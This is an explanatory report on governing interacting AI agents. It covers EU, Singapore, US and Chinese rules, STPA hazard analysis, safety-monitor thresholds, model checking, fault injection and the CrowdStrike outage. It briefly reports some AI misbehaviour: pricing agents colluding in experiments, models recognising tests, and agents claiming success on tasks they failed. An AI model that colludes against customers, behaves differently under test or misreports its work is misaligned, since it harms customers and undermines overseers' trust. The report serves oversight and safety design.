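
A participation agreement binds only the organisations that sign it. A limit can reach other organisations through a published standard that they choose to follow or a law that they have to obey. Suppose the insurer wants every outside agent to send it at most two requests per second. That limit could take four forms:

| Form | Whom it binds | Consequence of a breach | When it can take effect |
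|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Nobody | Others may refuse to deal with the agent | When developers adopt it |
| Contract or procurement term | The parties that sign | The other party can withhold payment, end the contract or sue | When the parties agree |
| Code of practice | Companies that sign up to it | A regulator can ask how else the company is meeting the law | When the drafters finish it and the regulator accepts it |
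| Statute | Every company within its scope | A regulator can impose penalties | When legislators have passed it and any transition period has ended |

Rules with stronger enforcement usually take longer to come into effect. On January 22, 2026, Singapore launched guidance for organisations that deploy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It published a revised version in May. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, 40 months later.

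Legislators can also combine these forms. In the EU, a statute often states a general duty, and European standards bodies then write a harmonised standard with the technical detail. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities start by assuming it complies with the statute. If a harmonised standard contained the two-request limit, a developer could show compliance by measuring its agent's request rate.

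The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that the AI Act's codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no such presumption. Model providers may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The AI Act places extensive duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning those used for listed sensitive purposes or in certain regulated products. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, examines how these duties apply to interacting agents. Nugteren is a policy fellow at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and also works on responsible AI at Microsoft. Three articles matter most here:

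- Article 9 requires a provider to identify and analyse reasonably foreseeable risks.
- Article 72(2) requires it to analyse the system's interactions once the system is on the market.
- Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents.

These articles require assessments and reports, but none sets a boundary that a program could check. If the law classed the insurer's assessment agent as high-risk, its supplier would have to study how it deals with repair companies' agents, but would still decide how many requests are too many.

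Nugteren argues that as agents from different developers increasingly work together, providers can less easily call the risks unforeseeable. Because providers cannot test an agent against every partner it might meet, Nugteren suggests testing types of situation instead, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and partners with different goals. Under this proposal, model providers would document what they know about interactions and disclose where they have done no multi-agent tests. The companies that build and deploy agents would test them in their own settings.

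The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. On July 24, 2026, the European Union published the Omnibus, which postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems with listed purposes and to August 2, 2028, for those in regulated products. The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. The postponement covers Article 9 and the rules that define high-risk systems, so Articles 72 and 73 will probably apply to little until the new dates.

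A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Nugteren raises a related problem with agents that adapt as they interact, because the Act treats modifications as separate events and gives no clear test for gradual learning.

In May 2026, the European Commission published two sets of draft guidelines that address agents. Under the draft on high-risk classification, several agents that together influence a high-risk decision count as one system, so a supplier cannot avoid its duties by splitting the work. Nugteren welcomes this but points out that it covers only agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose. It would not cover harm that arises when the insurer's agents interact with a repair company's agents if neither group served such a purpose. It also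 would not cover most encounters in what Reid and colleagues call an open environment.

The other draft concerns Article 50, which requires providers to inform people when they are dealing with an AI system. If a provider cannot reliably tell whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to do so. An investigator could check this from a record of messages. However, the rule does not limit what agents do to one another.

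### Collusion and miscoordination in the EU's code

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents fail: miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to cooperate; conflict, in which agents with competing goals harm each other or outsiders; and collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of others, such as customers.

The EU addresses some of these failures through its rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the language models inside most agents. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2, 2026, for new models and from August 2, 2027, for existing ones, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Omnibus did not change when the AI Office's full enforcement role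 begins.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary code that helps providers comply. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies to only a limited number of providers. As Nugteren describes it, the chapter requires these providers to evaluate propensities, or behavioural tendencies, that include collusion and miscoordination. It also lists interaction with other AI systems as a relevant capability and includes techniques for safe ecosystems of agents among its required mitigations.

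These provisions require evaluation and mitigation, but Nugteren thinks they still need to be translated into concrete testing standards. Until then, a provider that finds its model colluding in 5% of tests has no common figure to compare that rate with.

Testing one model at a time also misses some dangers. In an experiment that Nugteren cites, two models that were each safe alone, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases together and in under 3% separately. Both models are now old, and the study was about people who combine models to misuse them, but testing either model alone would still have understated the risk of using them together.

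### Singapore's limits on permissions

Singapore's guidance imposes no penalties, but some of its recommendations are easier to check than the EU's duties. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), added multi-agent risks in its May revision. It describes the same three failures as Hammond. For example, a support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints may conflict with a second agent that blocks refunds above a threshold.

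The guidance sets no numerical limit on such failures. Instead, it recommends limits on what each agent can do:

- Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically and that links it to a supervising agent, a person or a department.
- An agent should have only the tools and data it needs for its task.
- A person should not be able to give an agent more authority than that person has.
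- Where possible, an organisation should block a forbidden tool instead of relying on a prompt that tells the agent not to use it.

A program can check the third of these by comparing two sets of permissions. If a claims employee may approve payments of up to $5,000, an agent acting for that employee could not have the insurer's $10,000 limit. These limits do not replace limits on a group, such as the insurer's 50 payment agents.

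IMDA also advises organisations to settle each side's obligations in their contracts with suppliers, and to ask for features such as a separate identity token for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a supplier cannot provide these, the organisation should consider an alternative or give the agent less access to sensitive data.

One of IMDA's case studies describes a strict limit on interaction. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, uses software from many suppliers, and much of it now contains agents. By default, MSD keeps each supplier's agents within that supplier's own products, because their behavior across different suppliers' products may not have been exhaustively tested. An outside auditor could check whether MSD follows this rule, and MSD did not need a law to adopt it.

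### Work in the United States and China

NIST, the US standards institute, has begun work on common technical standards for agents. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which ANSI reported in February (*NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026), has three parts: support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The announcement sets no limits on how agents interact. Companies would have to follow any resulting standards only if a contract or law required it.

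The University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management profile for agents in the same month. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, the profile requires benchmark tests that compare how well agents perform as a group and individually. Paliskara and colleagues' comparison of one shared agent with one agent per user shows what such a test can reveal. The profile also warns that models can sometimes recognise a test, which makes collusion harder to assess. An organisation cannot determine from test results alone how much worse a group may perform before it should stop using the group.

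A technical committee of China's industry ministry has started a project on general security requirements for AI agents, according to *AI Standards for Global Impact* by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. CAICT, a Chinese state research academy, has also built a testbed that covers protocols, benchmarks, collaboration between agents, and security. The collaboration tests could provide measures for a future standard, but ITU mentions no specific limit that agents would have to meet.

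### Five proposals from September 2026

On September 2, 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* presented a memo that grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The memo sets out five areas for action, which can be compared with measures that already exist or that legislators have adopted:

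| Area | Proposal | Closest measure so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent identifiers and registries of models | Singapore's advice that each organisation identify its own agents |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems, including conflict and collusion | The EU code's evaluations of individual models |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | The AI Act's duty on each provider to analyse interactions |
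| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | The AI Act's incident reports by individual providers |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and procurement standards | Singapore's advice on contracts with suppliers |

Most of the measures in the right-hand column apply only within a single model or organisation, while the memo is about what happens between models and between organisations. Automatic containment would most resemble the mechanisms in financial markets, from which the memo also draws lessons.

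European standards are one possible route. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, the joint European committee on AI standards, joined the panel when the foundation discussed the five areas at a seminar on September 10.

### Precise rules or duties about outcomes

A prescriptive rule would limit each agent to two requests per second. An outcome-based duty would require the agent's owner not to overload other companies' services, but would let the owner choose how. The numeric limit is easier to check and, by Kaplow's argument, cheaper to apply millions of times, but the duty adapts better to new technology and is harder to evade. A duty not to collude would have covered Anthropic's pricing agents even after they lost their private channel, but a regulator could enforce it only by showing that they had colluded.

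The AI Act tries to combine the two by pairing broad duties with detailed standards. The Omnibus exposed a weakness in this approach, because late standards delayed the duties. The European Union concluded that the missing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies can reasonably complain, since a firm that builds its controls before the standard appears may have to rebuild them. But the delay postpones protection for the public. Nugteren sees the delay as extra time to work out how the rules should apply to groups of agents.

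Deciding which agents the strictest rules should cover involves a similar choice. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, argues that the new risks from agents may justify adding to the Act's list of high-risk purposes. Yousefi and colleagues, whom Nugteren also cites, want a system to be classed as high-risk automatically once it is sufficiently autonomous. Nugteren takes the idea seriously but would not treat autonomy as a simple yes or no. A regulator should also consider whether an agent can start actions without a prompt, and whether it has access only to a search engine or also to a bank account.

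One compromise in the discussion that ITU reports would require an agent to supply evidence before it acts. A standard would require a model of the system in which the agent works, a definition of safe behaviour in that model, and evidence that the agent's actions meet the definition. Civil engineers already work this way, with physical models, load limits and design files. Ciliberto and colleagues' Proof-Carrying Contracts have the same structure. A standards body could prescribe the form of the evidence and leave each industry to define its own safe outcomes.

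### Who should write the standards

NIST's initiative gives industry the leading role. Companies that build agents know how agents fail and can change a protocol quickly, and both MCP and A2A came from companies. IMDA also drew on feedback from more than 60 companies when it revised its framework. But established firms may write standards that suit their own products, a risk Dickinson raises about laws, or leave out harms that fall mainly on other people.

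Civil-society groups therefore want a larger public role. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, writing in Tech Policy Press, call for registries of AI models, unique system identifiers and central incident reporting as a basis for public oversight. Nugteren wants users, researchers and civil-society groups to be able to report suspected multi-agent incidents, because they may notice patterns across several providers that cannot be seen in any one company's logs. The Commission's draft guidelines on incident reports include no way for them to do so.

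The EU's code mixes the two approaches, since the companies that follow it help to interpret it, but with a public body in the chair. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, including companies, academics, rightsholders and civil-society groups. According to the European Commission, companies that signed it have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently.

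People also disagree about where to start. ITU reports a conclusion that security standards for groups of agents should begin with the governance of single agents. This is practical because investigators cannot explain a failure in a group unless they can identify each agent and read its log. But a standards body that stopped there would miss failures that arise only when agents interact.

### Harm that no single agent caused

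Suppose the insurer's agents and a repair company's agents misread each other's messages, and a claimant loses $9,000. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems to report them to national authorities. If both sets of rules applied here, each company would report only what was in its own logs, and no authority would receive the whole exchange.

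Even with complete logs, investigators may not be able to tell which agent caused a failure. In a 2025 study that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a group's failure in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of cases. Current models may do better, but the experts' difficulty suggests that some failures have no obvious cause. Nugteren wants the AI Office to develop procedures for joint investigations across providers, starting with pilots.

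### Testing the "Accountability Horizon"

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, turn this difficulty into a mathematical argument. They model a group of people and AI agents with at least one feedback loop that includes both. For example, the insurer's assessment agent might pass proposals to the payment agent, which passes results to an employee, who sends corrections back to the assessment agent.

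Two numbers from 0 to 1 describe how independent each AI agent is. Executive autonomy, *x*, is the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy, *e*, is the share of the information in its beliefs that its supervisor's beliefs do not reveal. The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a policy aligned with its supervisor and a policy of its own, based on private information.
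- An agent has some ability to foresee an outcome if, and only if, it can influence that outcome.
- Feedback in a loop dies down, so the group settles into a single stable pattern.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for dividing responsibility legitimately:

- Only those who influenced an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
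- At least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- The shares add up to 100%.

Let *a* be the lowest value of *x* · *e* among the AI agents in mixed loops, and *k* the number of members in the smallest such loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, and that no member can foresee them with a probability above 1 − *a*. The shares can then add up to at most *k*(1 − *a*). This is less than 100%, and a legitimate division is impossible, if:

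*a* > 1 − 1/*k*

For the group of the insurer's employee and two agents, *k* is 3 and the threshold is about 0.667. If both agents have *x* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.8, then *a* is 0.72. Each member can bear at most 28% of the responsibility, or 84% together, so 16% belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight cannot close this gap unless they make the agents less autonomous.

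None of their three worked examples crosses the threshold. A medical system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667, and a government office has no mixed loop. The trading system crosses the threshold only after they raise its autonomy to 0.70, which leaves 10% of the responsibility unassigned. They chose these autonomy values instead of measuring them in real systems. Their simulations of 3,000 random groups match the formula, but they acknowledge that this confirms only the model's internal consistency.

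The proof has a gap at the step that limits foresight to 1 − *a*. Private knowledge adds little to a member's forecast if that member cannot see the others' plans, but the forecast can still be high. Suppose 90% of claims in the insurer's loop end in a delay. An employee who knows only this figure can predict a delay with 90% probability, far above the supposed maximum of 28%. The bound in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the main argument leaves it out. With three members at 90%, the shares can easily add up to 100%, so the theorem fails for common outcomes.

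Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a driver runs a red light with a 1% chance of causing a crash, and the crash happens. The second condition caps the driver's responsibility at 1%, which leaves nearly all of the responsibility for the crash unassigned even though no AI was involved. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, and do not cap liability at the probability of harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a legitimate division always exists below their threshold, but this result depends on their assumption that the members' probabilities add up to at least 100%.

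Even a corrected theorem would apply only when responsibility must be divided into individual shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that making groups responsible could avoid the problem, and cite joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for all of an indivisible harm. The claimant could then recover the full $9,000 from either the insurer or the repair company, and the two could divide the cost under their participation agreement. The claimant would need to identify only one responsible company that could pay, and agent identifiers and compulsory insurance would make that easier.

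## How limits are chosen, tested and changed

Somebody has to decide what a limit forbids, set any number in it, test it and later change it without causing a new failure. This applies whether the limit comes from a law, a contract or the insurer's own engineers.

### From a loss to a written limit

Leveson's method for finding the constraints a system needs is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It starts from the outcomes that people want to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. In the *STPA Handbook*, Thomas divides it into four steps:

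1. State the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that rule those hazards out.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback returns.
3. Examine each command for circumstances in which it would create a hazard.
4. Work out why a controller might give such a command, or why a safe command might fail to take effect.

A loss is harm to something that people value, such as life, money or privacy. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control whether the wind carries radioactive material to a city, but they can control whether the plant releases that material, so the release is the hazard.

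Suppose the insurer wants to avoid paying money it does not owe. A corresponding hazard is "the insurer has paid more than it owes for one damaged item". The wording names no component because analysts given a hazard such as "the payment agent malfunctions" would tend to overlook cases in which every agent works as designed. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the insurer must not pay more than it owes for one damaged item. The insurer also wants to protect customers who need their money, so it adds a second hazard, that a valid claim stays unpaid.

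In the control structure, the assessment agent approves claims, the payment agent orders payments, and the payment service instructs the bank. The bank's confirmations travel back the same way. Thomas lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe, which the analysts apply to the command "pay":

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The payment agent does not pay an approved claim | Valid claim unpaid |
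| Given in the wrong circumstances | The payment agent pays for a car after another agent has already done so | Overpayment |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The payment agent pays again before it learns whether the first attempt succeeded | Overpayment |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Weekly hotel payments continue after a family has moved home | Overpayment |

The fourth step is to look for reasons. One is a claim submitted both by phone and online and approved twice. Another is a retry after the bank's confirmation arrives late.

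Unique payment numbers already guard against sending the same payment twice, but not against paying two claims for the same damage, because each claim produces its own number. The limit therefore has to refer to the damage: "For each policy, incident date and damaged item, the payment service sends no more than one approved amount, and it checks and records the total in one step. It holds any further approval for the same item until an employee has compared the claims." The second sentence keeps the limit from blocking legitimate payments, because a repairer may find hidden damage that entitles a customer to a second payment.

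*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In the paper's example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting but reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues. The analysis produces two requirements for the agent, which must keep private details out of such emails and promptly tell attendees about changes.

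A program cannot check "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues rewrite the second requirement as a rule about tool calls. One email to every attendee must directly follow each update to an event. For the first requirement, they propose that tools label their data as private or public, so that a program can keep private data out of emails unless the user confirms.

STPA still depends on somebody thinking of each hazard, such as a customer submitting a claim twice. Language models can help find hazards, but they may also miss some. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and derives 29 principles for the tool and the system around it. It ties each principle to the specific point in the code that enforces it.

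### Missed dangers and false alarms

A monitor that scores payments for signs of fraud needs a threshold above which it flags them, unlike the rule against paying twice. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the risk of a false alarm (flagging something safe) from the risk of a missed detection (passing something unsafe). Raising the threshold lowers the first risk and increases the second.

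When danger is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one interaction in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous interactions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million interactions:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | About 10,000 |
| Passed | 1 | About 9,989,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

The monitor raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. In general, if *p* is the share of interactions that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangers that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless interactions that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is:

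*p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

Here that is about 1%. Catching every danger would barely change it. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%.

If the insurer makes 100,000 payments a day, such a monitor flags about 101 of them, one of which is dangerous. A 15-minute halt for every alarm would add up to 25 hours of halts a day. Holding only the flagged payments would delay about 100 harmless ones. A full halt makes more sense when alarms cluster, for example when 20 arrive in a minute instead of the usual one every 14 minutes. But a hailstorm could also produce such a cluster, so the threshold for a full halt needs to be set carefully.

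If a monitor raises about a hundred alarms a day, an employee who reviews ten an hour needs about ten hours to check them. Lowering the alarm threshold adds to this load, and tired reviewers miss more real dangers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy falls as the workload rises. Suppose a strict monitor catches 99% of dangers but sends reviewers so many alarms that they recognise only 70% of the real ones. The monitor and reviewers together then stop about 69% of dangers. With a looser monitor that catches 90%, they stop about 86% if the lighter workload lets reviewers recognise 95% of the real alarms.

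Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload per reviewer. When alarms exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) instead ranks alarms so that people can review the most likely false alarms first, but leaves the monitor's original decisions in force.

A second check can also help. If it confirms 99% of real dangers and clears 99% of false alarms, about one false alarm remains for each real danger detected, and the two checks together catch 98% of dangers. However, this works only if the checks make different mistakes, and two copies of the same model often make the same ones.

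The right threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of other models' work. Giving overseers a detailed record of the steps behind the work reduced missed errors from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The record is therefore worth providing only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one item in 100,000 were flawed, a miss would have to do about 1.5 million times as much harm. A simpler change, labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described, cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

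Measured false-alarm rates for agents can be far above 0.1%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general-purpose monitoring rules caught about 70% of attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Human review is more practical when failures are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for false successes, which are runs in which an agent reports success on a task it has failed. On τ²-bench, a small statistical detector flagged 10% of runs and found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes.

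### Checking every order of events

A limit with a sensible threshold can still fail when components act at the same time. Engineers have three main ways to look for such failures before they cause harm:

| Method | What engineers examine | What it finds best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A small, precise description of the design | Rare orders of events that break a rule | Coding mistakes and anything left out of the description |
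| Multi-agent simulation | Real agents in an artificial setting | Group behaviour such as collusion | Rare events and conditions that the setting lacks |
| Fault injection | The actual software, sometimes in live use | Fallbacks, retries and alerts that do not work | Faults that nobody thought to inject |

Suppose two of an insurer's payment agents handle the same claim. Each checks whether the claim has been paid, sends the money and then records the payment. These six steps can happen in 20 orders. Only the two in which one agent finishes before the other starts are safe. In the other 18, both agents find the claim unpaid and both pay it. If each agent takes a few milliseconds, they will rarely overlap, and the insurer could test for months without seeing a double payment. A model checker would find the fault because it examines all 20 orders.

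*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) explains how Amazon's engineers check designs with TLA+, a language for describing them mathematically. The engineers write down the design, the properties it must keep, and the events that can disturb it, such as crashes and lost messages. A program then checks whether the properties hold in every sequence of events that their description allows.

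In the DynamoDB database, the checker found a fault that could lose customers' data. Reviews and extensive testing had missed the fault, which took at least 35 steps to trigger. In another case, the checker took seconds to find a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. Engineers had already designed and reviewed a repair, but the checker found another sequence in which the bug still occurred. A stronger repair passed the check. The insurer could likewise use a model to test a change to a limit before anyone installs it.

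Amazon's engineers have written more than 100 TLA+ models, according to *TLA+ at AWS*. An Amazon paper quoted on a TLA+ discussion list describes checking DynamoDB's core replication protocol, but the race condition that caused the database's October 2025 outage was in separate software that managed network addresses.

After the outage, Demirbas reproduced the race in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), using a model of one planning program and two updating programs. The first version treated each update as a single uninterrupted step, and no fault appeared. Splitting the update into three steps exposed the race. Similarly, if reading, paying and recording count as one step in the insurer's example, only the two safe orders remain. Demirbas knew what to look for, so the exercise does not show that engineers would have chosen the right level of detail beforehand.

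A complete search quickly becomes impractical as components are added. Each payment agent in the example takes three steps, so it can be at one of four points before, between or after them. Two agents have 16 combinations, ten have about a million, and 50 have more than 10³⁰. Engineers therefore often check a small version of the system and rely on faults appearing there. Doshi and colleagues also limited the length of the sequences when they checked their calendar agent's rules with Alloy, a similar tool. Alloy quickly found leaks of private data without the rules, but found none within that length once the rules were applied. The agent could still move a meeting and notify people under the rules.

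Code can also be faulty when the design is correct. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe a partial remedy, PObserve, which compares logs from running systems with the behaviour that a model of the design allows. They also use simulation to study overload that outlasts its cause, because an overloaded system can become too slow to be useful without breaking any logical rule in the model.

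### Simulating a group of agents

Engineers cannot write a full TLA+ description of how a language model will behave, so they have to run agents and observe them. Testing each agent alone is not enough. *MAEBE* (2025) compared models' answers to moral questions when they worked alone and in groups, and found that their separate answers did not predict the group's, partly because of peer pressure to converge on an answer. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) cites two general ways in which safe components produce unsafe behaviour, neither of which can occur when an agent is tested without partners: the components interact in a way nobody anticipated, or they behave unexpectedly along a known connection.

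Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built simulations of 15 such risks. In one, three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 each and could send one another messages over ten rounds. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. They ran each version of the prompt five times:

| Prompt | Collusive runs |
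|---|---|
| Basic instructions to maximise profit | 1 of 5 |
| Added advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| Added advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

Some of these agents colluded, as in Anthropic's pricing experiment, but five runs are too few to rank the prompts. If the true rate of collusion were one run in three, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no collusion in five runs.

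Simulations can also help compare rules. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents each needed ten hours on one processor, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that had just finished a stage of its work could move another agent to the front of the queue. When promotion was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other and use up the cheap hours, so the second could not finish. When each promotion cost $80, the two agents cooperated only temporarily, and such failures were rarer. A platform operator could test a proposed fee this way before introducing it.

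Rare failures are much harder to find by simulation. Engineers need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, and even one pass through MAMUBench uses billions of tokens. Reid and colleagues add that a simulation may not resemble the deployed system, because agents adapt to one another and connections change after deployment. They recommend starting with a few agents and a narrow set of actions, then making the tests gradually more realistic.

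### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. It tests the actual code, including safeguards that would otherwise run only in an emergency. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which incorrect handling of non-fatal errors triggered 92% of catastrophic failures in the systems examined. Error-handling code runs less often than the code for normal operation and is usually more complicated. Amazon.com ran 733 fault-injection experiments to prepare for its Prime Day sale in 2024.

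The insurer could make 1% of its calls to the bank fail for five minutes. Engineers would check that retries stay within their budget, that nobody gets paid twice and that an alert reaches the right employee. They should run the experiment on a copy of the system first, and on live payments only after they have tested a way to stop it.

For AI agents, Reid and colleagues suggest injecting faults such as missing sub-agents, corrupted handoffs and contradictory tool results. They also recommend placing known errors among the cases that employees review and measuring how many the employees catch. Injecting a fault shows only how the system handles that fault under the test conditions. For example, cutting the bank connection on a quiet day may not show what happens when it fails during a hailstorm.

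### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

Testing has to continue after a limit takes effect, because a change to a safeguard can do more damage than the danger it is meant to stop. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike frequently sends the sensor files of detection rules to respond to new threats without changing its code. On July 19, 2024, one of these files sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

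CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template for detection rules, introduced that February, that defined 21 input fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Until July, every rule based on the template accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never had to read it. A rule added that month required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed the computer.

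Several checks had failed to catch the error:

- The 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field.
- A stress test of the template passed for a similar reason, and so did several earlier releases.
- A program called the Content Validator examined the new file, but it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- The sensor did not check whether a value existed before trying to read it.

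In contract terms, the rule file assumed 21 values and the sensor guaranteed 20. The validator checked the file against the template's definition instead of the sensor, so it relied on the same wrong assumption and missed the mismatch. The earlier releases provided little evidence that this one would work, because none had used the faulty field.

CrowdStrike added checks that compare the two numbers when it builds the sensor and while the sensor runs. It also extended its tests to specific values in every field. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

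### Versions, stages and rollback

CrowdStrike concluded that it should have released the rules in stages, and it now does. A new file first goes to a small test group, often called a canary. If no problems appear, it goes to larger and larger groups, with a wait after each so that engineers can look for crashes or a surge in false alarms. If they find a problem, they restore the previous version. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates. If the first group had contained 0.1% of the 8 million computers, the faulty file would have crashed about 8,000 of them.

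Waiting leaves computers in the later groups unprotected against a new attack. The insurer has the same problem when it wants to block a fraud it has just discovered. It can shorten the waiting periods for an urgent rule, but the CrowdStrike failure is a good reason not to skip the first group.

A staged release can also miss problems that appear only when many components change. Letting one payment agent send three requests per second instead of two does no harm, but making the same change to all 50 agents overloads the service, as in the hailstorm. Engineers have to calculate or simulate the effect of changing every agent before they extend the release.

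Each version of a limit needs a number, and the log should record which version applied to each decision. If a customer asks why the service refused a $12,000 payment in March, an employee can see that version 3 was in force, with a ceiling of $10,000. Version numbers also let engineers restore the same earlier version of a limit in every component.

A rollback needs testing too. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by removing new code from servers that were working correctly. A computer that crashes every time it starts may be unable to download a repaired file. If a faulty limit has let through 500 wrong payments, restoring the old limit does not recover the money.

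Limits also need review dates because conditions can change. If repair costs rise 5% a year, a $10,000 ceiling will cover in four years only what about $8,200 covers today, so the service will block more valid claims. The insurer could record its reasons for the ceiling and review them every year and after any serious incident. US exchanges repeatedly revised their price bands as problems appeared in trading data.

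### Exceptions and the authority to loosen a limit

No limit suits every emergency. After a hailstorm, the insurer may need to raise its hourly cap from $1 million to $2 million so that families do not wait for hours. It can decide beforehand who may raise the cap, by how much and for how long. If the cap returns to normal automatically after 24 hours, nobody has to remember to restore it.

Routine exceptions are more dangerous because people can stop checking them. Suppose employees may approve payments that the monitor has flagged, and 1% of those payments are dangerous. An employee who approves 50 without looking has about a 60% chance of doing no harm, and may then conclude that checking is unnecessary. Employees also notice the delays from checking every day, but not the frauds it prevents. They may begin to approve payments in batches, so that the written limit is still in force but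 no longer stops any payments.

Doshi and colleagues warn that too many requests for confirmation make people approve by habit, and propose asking only when a decision could cause a real loss. The insurer can also track how often employees override each limit. If they approve nearly every valid claim between $10,000 and $12,000 after a proper check, the ceiling is probably too low, and the insurer should raise it openly and test the new version. If approvals rise while reviewers spend less time on each one, the reviewers probably need help.

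Stopping a component should require less authority than loosening its limit. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow or withdraw access to a tool. The *STPA Handbook* notes the advantage of letting several operators abort an operation without going through a chain of command. A needless stop harms customers who are waiting for money, but the insurer can usually resume the payments, whereas it may never recover money paid out because a limit was loosened.

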